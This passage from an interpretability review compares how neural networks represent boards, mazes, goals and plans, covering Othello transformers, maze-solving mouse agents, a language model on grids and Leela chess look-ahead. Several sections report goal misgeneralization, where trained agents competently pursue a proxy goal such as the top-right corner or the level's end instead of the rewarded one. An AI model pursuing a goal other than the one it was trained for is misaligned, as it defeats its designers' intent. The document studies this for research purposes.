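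Yuan and Søgaard also tried to find *W* without any pairs, which is harder. They trained a second network to classify which model an activation came from, and trained *W* to increase that network's errors. They then refined *W* as in step 3.

They report scores for seven pairs of models, each trained once on human championship games and once on random games. The scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 with paired positions and from 0.73 to 0.97 without them. For Bart and Mistral on random games, the score was much higher without paired positions (0.97) than with them (0.79). This is odd, since paired positions supply extra information, and it suggests caution about what the scores measure.

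The models in this comparison also played poorly. Yuan and Søgaard aligned models that had been trained on only 20,000 games, and these chose an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time on random games. With the full training data, all seven architectures had error rates below 0.1%. An accurate grasp of the rules can hardly explain the similarity between models that hadn't yet learned them. The models may instead share something easier to learn, such as how many moves have been made or which squares are filled. A comparison with untrained models would help to settle this, given how similar untrained language models were in Usama and Chang's experiment.

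Comparing networks at the final layer may also overstate how similarly they represent the board. A transformer's last step multiplies the final layer's activations by a fixed set of weights to get a score for each possible move. If two networks predict the same moves, this multiplication must be able to extract the same scores from their final activations. Those activations will therefore align to some degree even if the networks represent the board differently. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and networks could encode them similarly at the last layer but quite differently in earlier layers.

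In the original network, nonlinear probes recovered the board less accurately from the eighth and final layer than from the seventh, with error rates of 4.6% and 1.7%. Yuan and Søgaard compared GPT-2 with Flan-T5 layer by layer and found that the two were most similar near the top and less similar at the beginning, which fits shared predictions at least as well as a shared board.

A better test would align the two networks' middle layers, then use one network's direction for "mine" to flip a disc in the other's representation of the board. If the second network's predictions changed to fit the new board, the two representations would share a causal role as well as a geometry.

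### One board for two sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) ran a similar test, but compared two games inside one network. They trained transformers on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move next to any disc of their own colour. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

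For the variants with different rules, Chawla and colleagues trained board probes on one game and used the probes' directions to edit the board in the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with that game's own probes. The network therefore represents both boards in much the same way, even where the two games' probe directions are only moderately similar.

With scrambled names, the probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. After a rotation, it was 0.98. Part of that similarity comes from the rotation itself, since there were only 192 directions to match in a space of 512 dimensions. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same treatment. Chawla and colleagues then fed the network an ordinary game and rotated its activations partway through, and it predicted the right moves under the scrambled names. A single rotation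 worked at every layer except the last.

These results are stronger than the scores for separate models because the interventions test how the network uses the code. But the two games shared one set of weights, and reusing the same board code saves capacity. That saving gives no reason to expect separately trained networks to use the same code. Chawla and colleagues also trained each model only once, so they could not check whether a second run would give the same code up to a rotation.

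The network still has to apply the right rules to its shared representation of the board. Many openings are legal in both ordinary Othello and the variant that flips only the outermost discs, but the same opening leads to a different board in each game. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the games to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, the ordinary game's moves received 48% of the probability before any intervention. Steering these components raised that share to 68% or cut it to 1%, depending on the direction. A small part of the network can thus reverse how the network uses a representation that otherwise stays largely the same, much as the minus sign does in the avoiding agent.

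### Mazes and the effects of actions

Separate networks can also encode the same facts in different forms. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, studied two transformers that receive a maze as text and write out the path. The text lists which neighbouring cells are connected, with a semicolon after each connection, and then gives a start and a target. The networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. To keep track of word order, Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the text, while Terry used rotary encoding, which represents positions by rotating activations.

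In both networks, first-layer components gather the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations at these semicolons. They found one feature for each connection in Terry and two in Stan, one specific to the connection and a generic one that accompanied every connection. Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make a network plan a path as if the passage existed. Switching features off worked less well.

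Stan and Terry share content, but their geometries match only loosely. The generic feature makes Stan's connections more alike than Terry's, so a rotation can turn one code into the other only if the experimenter first subtracts what all the connections have in common. It is uncertain whether word-order encoding caused the difference, because Spies and colleagues examined only one network of each kind, and the two also differed in the number of attention heads, the components that move information between positions.

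The world models described so far are records of a state. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for convergence in networks that predict how actions change the state. Each system combined a fixed image network, which turned a camera picture into activations, with a predictor, a six-layer transformer that learned to forecast the next picture's activations from recent pictures and actions. The predictors had the same design but worked with different image networks. Three families of image network were transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and one was convolutional (ResNet). The five simulated tasks included steering through a maze and pushing an object.

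Li, Ma and colleagues used neighbour overlap to compare every predictor with a fully trained one that used DINOv2. The SigLIP and MAE predictors grew more similar to it during training. Overlap was usually lower between barely trained predictors than between their image networks, and it often rose again as the predictors learned, so the similarity was not simply inherited from similar image networks. The ResNet predictor stayed far from the others. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional design, but it was also by far the worst at two of the tasks, and under the Platonic hypothesis weak models should converge less.

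They also stitched predictors together, joining the first three layers of one to the last three of another through small trained adapters. In the simpler maze task, the stitched predictors succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. In a harder task with a wall, the result depended on the pair and on the order:

| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in the wall task |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 62% |
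| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0% |

Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to the weakness of the MAE predictor. But the predictor succeeded in 56% of attempts on its own, so its early layers must contain much of the information the task requires, in a form its own later layers can use. The other networks' later layers cannot use that information, at least through a small adapter.

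In these systems, the goal is separate from the predictor. A planning program receives a picture of the desired outcome, uses the predictor to forecast the results of many action sequences, and selects the sequence whose forecast is closest to the picture. The picture could be replaced with one of the opposite outcome without changing the predictor's weights.

### Does the network have a board or a bag of rules?

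Some researchers doubt that Othello transformers have a single board model. They describe the network as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that together give the right answer. Singh and colleagues give an example from a 2024 analysis. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one unit pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is often right because the move may well have captured a line of discs there. It is wrong if the move captured discs only in another direction and one of these three squares still holds a disc of the other colour. Other rules must then correct it.

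Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. They trained decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions, to predict each unit's activity from the board state and the latest move. In one late layer, short trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 units well. Many of these units respond to a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

When Singh and colleagues switched off the units for one such line, the probability of the move fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, excluding squares near the centre. It fell that far in only 8% of cases where a different line made the same move legal. The units follow the rules their trees describe, but in most cases the network predicted the move fairly well without them.

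A network might therefore predict legal moves from thousands of special cases. A second network could then predict them equally well from a different set of cases, and the two would have little in common except their predictions.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Probes may be able to read many descriptions of a game from the activations, but they cannot show which of these the network relies on when it learns something new. To test this, they gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a few labelled games, repeating the process many times with different labels. A network that organizes games by their boards should predict the same label for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and often different labels for sequences that lead to different boards.

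The Othello networks showed only a weak tendency to group games by board state. They had a stronger tendency to group games by their legal next moves, so they gave similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves. This strengthens the suspicion that similar final layers reflect similar predictions.

The main reply is that editing the encoded board changes the network's predictions to match, even when the edited board could never occur in a game. There would be no reason to expect this if the network used only rules that led straight from past moves to legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, when most squares are full, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computes the board, so it probably has shortcuts for such positions. But editing the board in the second half of the game still reduced the average number of errors from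 1.99 to 0.11.

The network may also use local rules to work out the board. A person can follow a game by updating the board after every move, but an eight-layer transformer cannot make 60 updates in sequence, so it has to combine many partial clues at once. The rule about A4 is one of these clues, and it changes the encoded board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare the activations passed between layers with scratch paper, on which some layers are still writing the world model while others already use it.

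On this view, the critics are right about the procedure, but it still produces the board state that the probes detect. Two networks could then compute the same board by different rules, converging on representations but not on algorithms, a distinction drawn by Barez and colleagues. The finding of Vafa and colleagues is harder to answer, because the board can be present in the middle layers and affect the predictions there, yet have little influence on what the network learns next. The board can fairly be called a world model under the definition used here, but the network may not use it for a new purpose.

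### Legal moves and winning moves

The main network in this work learned from random games, in which every legal move was equally likely. It therefore predicts best by giving each legal move the same probability, whether the move wins or loses the game. It has no aim of winning, and Nanda and colleagues contrast it with AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned to win.

Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 games from human championships, whose players were trying to win. Its activations also encode the board, though less accurately, with the best probes wrong 9.4% of the time. To compare how the two networks use the board, the researchers changed the encoded state of each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. Almost no squares mattered in the network trained on random games except those that made the move legal, whereas many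 other squares mattered in the championship network.

One would expect this if the championship network had learned something about strategy. But it learned to predict experts' moves rather than to win. It also trained on far fewer games, and its poorer encoding of the board might explain part of the difference.

The Othello counterpart of the approaching and avoiding agents would be two networks that learn by playing, one under the usual rules and one under rules that make the player with fewer discs the winner. The legal moves are the same in both games, and each network would need to represent which discs are its own. Probes for "mine" and "yours" could therefore match perfectly even if one network played to finish with more discs and the other with fewer. The evidence from Othello concerns world models, and studying goals requires agents that learned to reach one.

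## Goal locations in maze-solving agents

Researchers have looked for goals most closely in agents that steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained such agents to show that a network can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and assigns a probability to moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It earns a reward only when the mouse reaches the cheese. A program generated the mazes, so memorizing a few routes would not have been enough.

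In the simplest version, the cheese was in the top-right corner of every training maze. Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places, and the mouse still went to the top-right corner. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that in new situations an agent competently pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. If the mouse had got stuck in the new mazes, that would have been a failure of ability instead.

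To make this distinction precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of where an agent went. Either it was pursuing some reward *R*, or it was a "device" *d* that followed a fixed rule with no aim. Each reward and each device gets a prior weight η, and the two explanations give τ the probabilities

*p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)  and  *p*<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

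A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment while *p*<sub>agent</sub> is, on average, higher than *p*<sub>device</sub>. Langosco and colleagues computed both for a small grid where each square was a possible goal. A policy that walked to the goal's old square had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and failed when it started elsewhere. The calculation is impractical in large environments, and because it uses only behaviour, it can attribute a goal to a network without finding anything inside the network that corresponds to that goal.

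Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks with the same design. The first was trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner square, the second with it somewhere in the top-right 2 by 2 squares, and so on up to 15 by 15. The larger the region, the more often the mouse found cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it still had some tendency to go to the corner until the region was quite large. This is surprising because going to the corner is no longer a reliable way to earn the reward once the cheese can be elsewhere. They also report that misgeneralization was consistent across random seeds, although in other tasks the goal can depend on the seed.

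### An actor and a critic with different proxies

Langosco and colleagues found a sharper disagreement in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often this happened.

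Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with an actor-critic method. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses this estimate to measure whether a move turned out better than expected. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. To find out whether the actor was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so the actor had learned to move right. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, so it had learned to value getting there.

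The actor and the critic share almost all of their network. A diagram by Alex Turner, who later studied the maze agents, shows that each applies a single layer of weights to the same final activations. Langosco and colleagues used this design for all their games. The actor and the critic therefore have the same features available and differ only in how they weight them, so comparing their features would not reveal the conflict between them. Ordinary levels don't reveal it either, because running right and reaching the wall lead to the same place.

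### Predicting where the mouse will go

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of the maze network trained with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Outside the network's training conditions, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and occasionally to neither.

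Mini and colleagues first studied the mouse's behaviour. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and then split at a fork, which they call the decision square. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be correct 71.4% of the time.

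A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements, was right 82.4% of the time. It used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The greater any of these distances, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts rather than choosing between them at random. They also infer that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, because the straight-line distance should not affect an agent that responds only to the length of its route. The evidence for this inference is weaker. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork lowered accuracy only to 81.7%, and the two distances from the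 fork are so strongly correlated (0.89) that either can largely replace the other. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered it much more, to 75.9%.

Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 of the 15 networks, with about 550 mazes for each. They left out the first two because those never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

| As this distance grows, reaching the cheese becomes... | Less likely | No different | More likely |
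|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 13 networks | 0 | 0 |
| Fork to cheese, in steps | 13 networks | 0 | 0 |
| Fork to cheese, straight line | 9 networks | 3 | 1 |

The networks agree well on the first two distances, even though each learned from a different arrangement of cheese. This agreement is a similarity in preference, measured entirely from the networks' behavior.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

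About halfway through, the 5 by 5 network has 128 channels. Each is a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid over the maze, for 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and picked out, by eye, 11 channels in which a patch of high activation followed it. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive around the cheese and mostly slightly negative elsewhere.

To find out whether the network uses these channels, the researchers patched in activations from other mazes. If the channels encode only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should often change the mouse's choice. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere.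 The channels therefore influence behaviour largely through the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

A second test compared these channels with 11 others chosen at random and measured the average change in the probabilities of moves over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Patched channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
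| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a greater effect when the cheese moved, but the difference was modest. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that preceded the paper, reports that Turner had expected a stronger result and notes that the average may hide large changes at a few important squares.

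A change in the mouse's moves does not by itself show that the patched location attracts it, so the results from individual mazes are more informative. When the patched activations represented cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went there. When they represented cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, much as it often ignores real cheese far from that corner.

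Mini and colleagues then edited the channels by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point on the grid that corresponds to some chosen square, and the mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the cheese. To measure how well this works, they took the direct route from the start to the target and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its moves:

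score = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × ... × *p*<sub>t</sub>)<sup>1/*t*</sup>

If a route has three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.216 and the score is its cube root, 0.6. Taking the root allows a fair comparison between long and short routes.

In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares, and a smaller edit (+1.0) to all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores are modest, because a mouse that made the right move with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps would have only about a 1% chance of completing the route without a deviation, though it might still arrive by a detour. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the corner.

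Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese that they did not find. This redundancy makes the network harder to compare with another, because a researcher who matched only the clearest channel in each could miss much of what they have in common.

### Two vectors, each with one working direction

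The same team also controlled the mouse with steering vectors. For the *cheese vector*, they ran the network twice with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese and once without, and took the difference halfway through the network:

*v*<sub>cheese</sub> = *h*(with cheese) − *h*(without cheese)

They then subtracted this fixed vector at every later position of the mouse. At the starting square, the subtraction trivially gives the activations for a maze without cheese, but this is not guaranteed elsewhere because the mouse has moved. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork, while adding it had no effect.

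Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, observed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when it can get closer to the extreme corner of the picture. Turner used this observation to create the *top-right vector*. He opened a path to that corner, ran the network on the altered and original mazes, and took the difference. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there, and Turner wrote that he did not know why.

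One possible explanation is that later layers respond to each signal only within limits. Suppose a later unit's output equals its input signal but can't go below 0 or above 1. With cheese in view, the signal is already 1, so subtracting 1 switches the unit off but adding 1 changes nothing. In a maze with no path to the extreme corner, the signal for such a path is already 0, so adding 1 switches the unit on but subtracting 1 changes nothing. The top-right vector would then encode only the extra pull of an open path, and subtracting it would not affect the ordinary pull of the corner. This fits Turner's observation that adding five times the vector sometimes did little more than adding it once. Nobody has yet traced the later layers to see whether they work this way.

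When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner.

### Is a cheese channel a percept or a goal?

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as internal goal representations. A reader commenting on the blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might only encode the cheese's location.

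Their own experiments give some reason to ask that question. Subtracting the cheese vector often has exactly the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture, although in at least one maze it does not. The vector also works in another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of its original position. If the vector encoded how much the cheese attracts the mouse, subtracting it should weaken the attraction wherever the cheese was. Since it works only near one position, subtracting it is more like stopping the network from seeing cheese there.

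The mouse also fails to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes with a fork, even though the network's channels track the cheese's location. The choice between the cheese and the corner must therefore depend on more than where the cheese is.

A reply under the post defends the word "motivation", arguing that any motivation must consist of parts that are not themselves motivations. By this argument, a circuit that attracts the mouse to whatever place channel 55 marks can reasonably be called a motivation, and changing where the network places the cheese is one way to change what the mouse seeks. This fairly describes the whole circuit, which includes the later weights that make the mouse approach the marked place. But the channels alone could work equally well in a mouse that fled from cheese, as the encoding of the marked square does in the avoiding agent.

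*High level interpretability*, a 2023 proposal for detecting the objectives of AI systems, defines an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses. In the maze network, the location of the cheese would be an input to that criterion. The team wrote in the blog post that they did not understand in any depth how the later layers use the channels, so the criterion remains unidentified.

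The channels count as a goal-location representation only because the mouse usually heads for the location they track. If a second network had matching channels, the two networks would share a perceptual representation of the cheese, but a researcher would still have to find out how each network used it.

### A goal with nothing to see

The corner is a harder case because it contains no object and Mini and colleagues identified no channels for it. They suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the corner and that the top-right vector raises this priority. The vector therefore may not represent the corner's location, even though it often works in mazes other than the one it came from.

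But this vector may encode a place too. When Turner took it from a very small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse went to the middle of the large maze. A small maze fills only part of the picture, with padding around it, so its top-right corner can lie where the middle of a large maze would be. A vector that increased interest in the corner should have sent the mouse to the large maze's corner instead.

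Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether one of the maze networks tends to head for the corner. With no cheese in the maze, the network assigned a probability above 80% to moving up. To test whether it simply favored moving up, they built a maze in which the mouse could either go up or step left onto a route to the corner. The mouse went left with a probability of 96%. This is evidence that the network tends to head for the corner, but it comes from a single maze.

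Trim and Grayston also looked at early convolutional layers. They found channels that responded to walls, paths and the area around the mouse, but none that responded only to the cheese. Cheese channels may form in slightly later layers, where Mini and colleagues found theirs.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a 2023 study of the 5 by 5 network, compared two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes. High activation in this channel roughly means "go up", and high activation in channel 73 roughly means "go right".

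In mazes with the cheese in the training region, when channel 73 had a strong signal at a fork, the cheese lay to the right 98% of the time. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the cheese lay to the right of such forks only 33% of the time, and the corner lay to the right in the remaining cases. The mouse followed the signal 98% of the time in both sets of mazes. Part of the difference between 98% and 33% may arise because forks tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training region.

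The causal role of channel 121 was tested with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where moving up is usually a mistake. With the channel set to zero, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of 1,000 mazes, compared with 40% without the change.

These late channels encode the next move rather than a destination. They seem to combine the influence of the cheese with that of the corner, and the mouse moves in the direction with the strongest total. Every maze network may well have "go up" channels, because all of them have to choose between the same few moves. Two networks could share these channels and still send the mouse to completely different places.

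### The cheese vector in other networks

Most of this work concerns the internals of a single network, but Turner also tested whether subtracting the cheese vector worked in the other 14. He had deliberately avoided looking at results from those networks, and before he did, he gave an 80% probability that the subtraction would visibly work in at least 7 of them. It worked in nearly all of them. It did not work in the network trained with the cheese always in the corner square, which never goes out of its way for cheese and so had no cheese-seeking to remove. The result was ambiguous for the 2 by 2 network, which rarely goes to the cheese, and less clean for the 14 by 14 network.

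This replication tested a prediction made in advance and shows that the method generalizes, but it is weak evidence that the networks represent the cheese in the same way. Turner computed a new vector inside each network and judged the results by looking at maps of the mouse's preferred moves. He did not transfer a vector from one network to another, which would have required a map between their activations. Any network that responds to cheese must have different activations with and without it, and subtracting that difference will tend to make the network act as if the cheese were absent, however it encodes the cheese.

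In the terms used for perceptual concepts, the networks share content, and this content plays a roughly similar causal role in each. Whether they share geometry is unknown. The networks were trained on different mazes, so a mismatch between two of them could come from chance or from the different positions of the cheese. Training several networks on the same mazes from different random weights would distinguish these causes.

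The network trained with the cheese in the corner square is another useful test, because it never had to look for cheese. If it also has channels that track the cheese's position in a maze, such channels can exist without any tendency to pursue the cheese. If it has none, the case for treating the channels as part of the goal is stronger.

### A language model on a grid

The maze networks learned to seek cheese through millions of rewarded steps. GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied, received a text map and an instruction to reach the goal square. Its goal comes from the prompt, so it would head for a different square if the prompt specified one.

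To reconstruct the model's internal map, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the model's activations and a square's coordinates whether that square held a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing. Applying the probe to every square produces a complete map. A nonlinear probe got about 70% of the squares right, while a linear one averaged 39%. The map may therefore have a more complicated form than the cheese channels, which anyone can read by eye. But a linear probe can also fail because it was trained with the wrong labels, as the "mine" and "yours" labels in Othello showed.

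The probe nearly always included the true goal square among those it labelled as the goal, but it labelled many others too. A stricter test takes only the square with the highest probability of being the goal:

| Map size | True goal square labelled "goal" | "Goal" labels that were correct | Best single guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 99% | 30% | 80% |
| 9 by 9 | 93% | 18% | 52% |
| 11 by 11 | 83% | 15% | 37% |
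| 13 by 13 | 94% | 9% | 40% |
| 15 by 15 | 87% | 7% | 20% |

Even 20% is far better than chance, since the largest maps have up to 169 squares inside their outer walls. On those maps, the labelled squares were on average 2.3 steps from the goal, so the activations contain an approximate goal location.

Arghal and colleagues used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes came from a poor map or from failing to pursue the goal. Depending on map size, between 42% and 74% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures reflect an inaccurate map of the grid. But some agreement would occur by chance, because there are only four moves, two are often equally good, and moving the goal by a square or two on the map can easily turn a wrong move into a right one.

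The decoded map became less accurate after the model had reasoned about what to do. Overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of goal squares that the probe recovered fell from 83% to 56%. The next move, however, became easier to decode. In the first version of the study, from February 2026, a decoder predicted the first move correctly 40% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 54% from activations after it. Longer plans became harder to decode. The decoder got all of the first four moves correct 13% of the time before the reasoning and 9% after it, compared with 0.4% for guessing.

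Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the grid broadly towards representing the immediate choice. If so, a comparison of two models would depend on when the experimenter recorded their activations. Two models with similar maps before reasoning might look quite different afterwards because one had already chosen its next move.

Editing one activation in channel 55 could send the mouse to a new place. A probe can read the goal's location from GPT-OSS-20B, but this does not show that a similar edit would redirect the model. The model can attend to the map in its prompt again at every layer, so its moves may not depend on the copy of the location that the probe finds.

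The model's attraction to keys shows that a preference can interfere with the goal in the prompt. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. On the maps with two equally short routes, adding a useless key drew the model to one route and lowered its success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with goals from its training text, since collecting keys is common in games.

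Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a much smaller agent. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up one key. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it now needed only half of them. The two systems have almost nothing in common in design, input or training, but both pick up keys they don't need. Nobody has compared their activations, and their behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether anything inside them corresponds.

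## Look-ahead in a chess network and stored plans in Sokoban agents

An agent can reach a goal by picking one good move at a time, as the approaching agent does on its way to the marked square. This method fails when a move makes sense only because of what comes after it, such as giving up a knight in chess to force checkmate. Such moves also occur in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. Researchers have looked for signs that networks compute later moves in both games.

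The chess network shows *look-ahead*, meaning that it computes later moves to choose the present one. But it has no memory, so it starts again from the new position once the opponent has replied. The Sokoban agents, by contrast, keep many of their activations from one move to the next, so they can store a plan and carry it out.

### Sixty-four squares as tokens

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program that tries out possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network alone. This network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen inside it. A slightly smaller Leela network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without search, far better than most amateurs.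 The policy network was trained to imitate the results of searches run by an earlier version of Leela, so training favoured reaching the same conclusions as a search without running one.

Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has a set of activations for each of the 64 squares of the board, much as a language model has one for each token (a word or word fragment). Its attention heads can carry information from any square to any other. In the last step, the network computes a move's score from the activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares they involve.

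To test this, they needed positions where rules of thumb would give the wrong move. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play for both sides. They removed the puzzles that a much smaller Leela network could solve and those that the main network failed, which left about 22,500. They count each side's turn as one move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's follow-up.

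### A knight sacrifice on g6

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates by moving from d4 to h4.

Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted version of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. They chose changes that altered the main network's move but hardly affected the small network, because such changes should matter only to a network that looks further ahead. In this puzzle, the change was on h6. They then ran the main network on the original position, replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the corrupted position, and measured how far the log odds of the right move fell. The log odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

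Patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers because only h6 differs between the two inputs. In the late layers, the largest effect came from patching g6, where the knight lands. In the middle layers, it came from patching h4, which the rook would reach two moves later.

The same pattern appeared across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also patched the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the one where the first move lands. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

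If the network uses information on h4 to choose a move to g6, some part of the network must move that information from h4 to g6. Patching one of the 360 attention heads, the twelfth head in layer 12, had a much larger effect than patching any other. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, which determine how much each square receives from each other square. In the example, one of these weights determines how much g6 receives from h4. Jenner and colleagues set the corresponding weight to zero in every puzzle. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

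Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles where the line continued past the third move, they blocked the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of its destination square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because the piece isn't on that square yet, and its heads would be of little use there if the network processed only the present position.

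The last piece of evidence is a probe that predicts where the third move will land. It takes the activations *h* on the square where the first move lands, *t*, and on each candidate square *y*, and computes the score

score(*y*) = (*Uh*<sub>*y*</sub>) · (*Vh*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *U* and *V* are matrices that the probe learns. An attention head compares two squares in the same way. The probe converts the scores for all 64 squares into probabilities. After layer 12, its top choice was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

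The 92% applies to a favourable set of positions. The network solves all of these puzzles, the opponent's reply is nearly forced, and the experimenters supply the first move. In an ordinary position, the third move depends on what the opponent does, so there may be no single correct third move to predict. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Selecting hard puzzles also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. In the other 17%, the effects were generally weaker, and the single weight in the twelfth head mattered less than the other 4,095 weights combined.

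### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied this dependence on the type of position in the same network. It sorted puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land, giving each new square the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 (square 1) and the third on h4 (square 2). A puzzle whose first three moves all land on different squares is a 123 puzzle.

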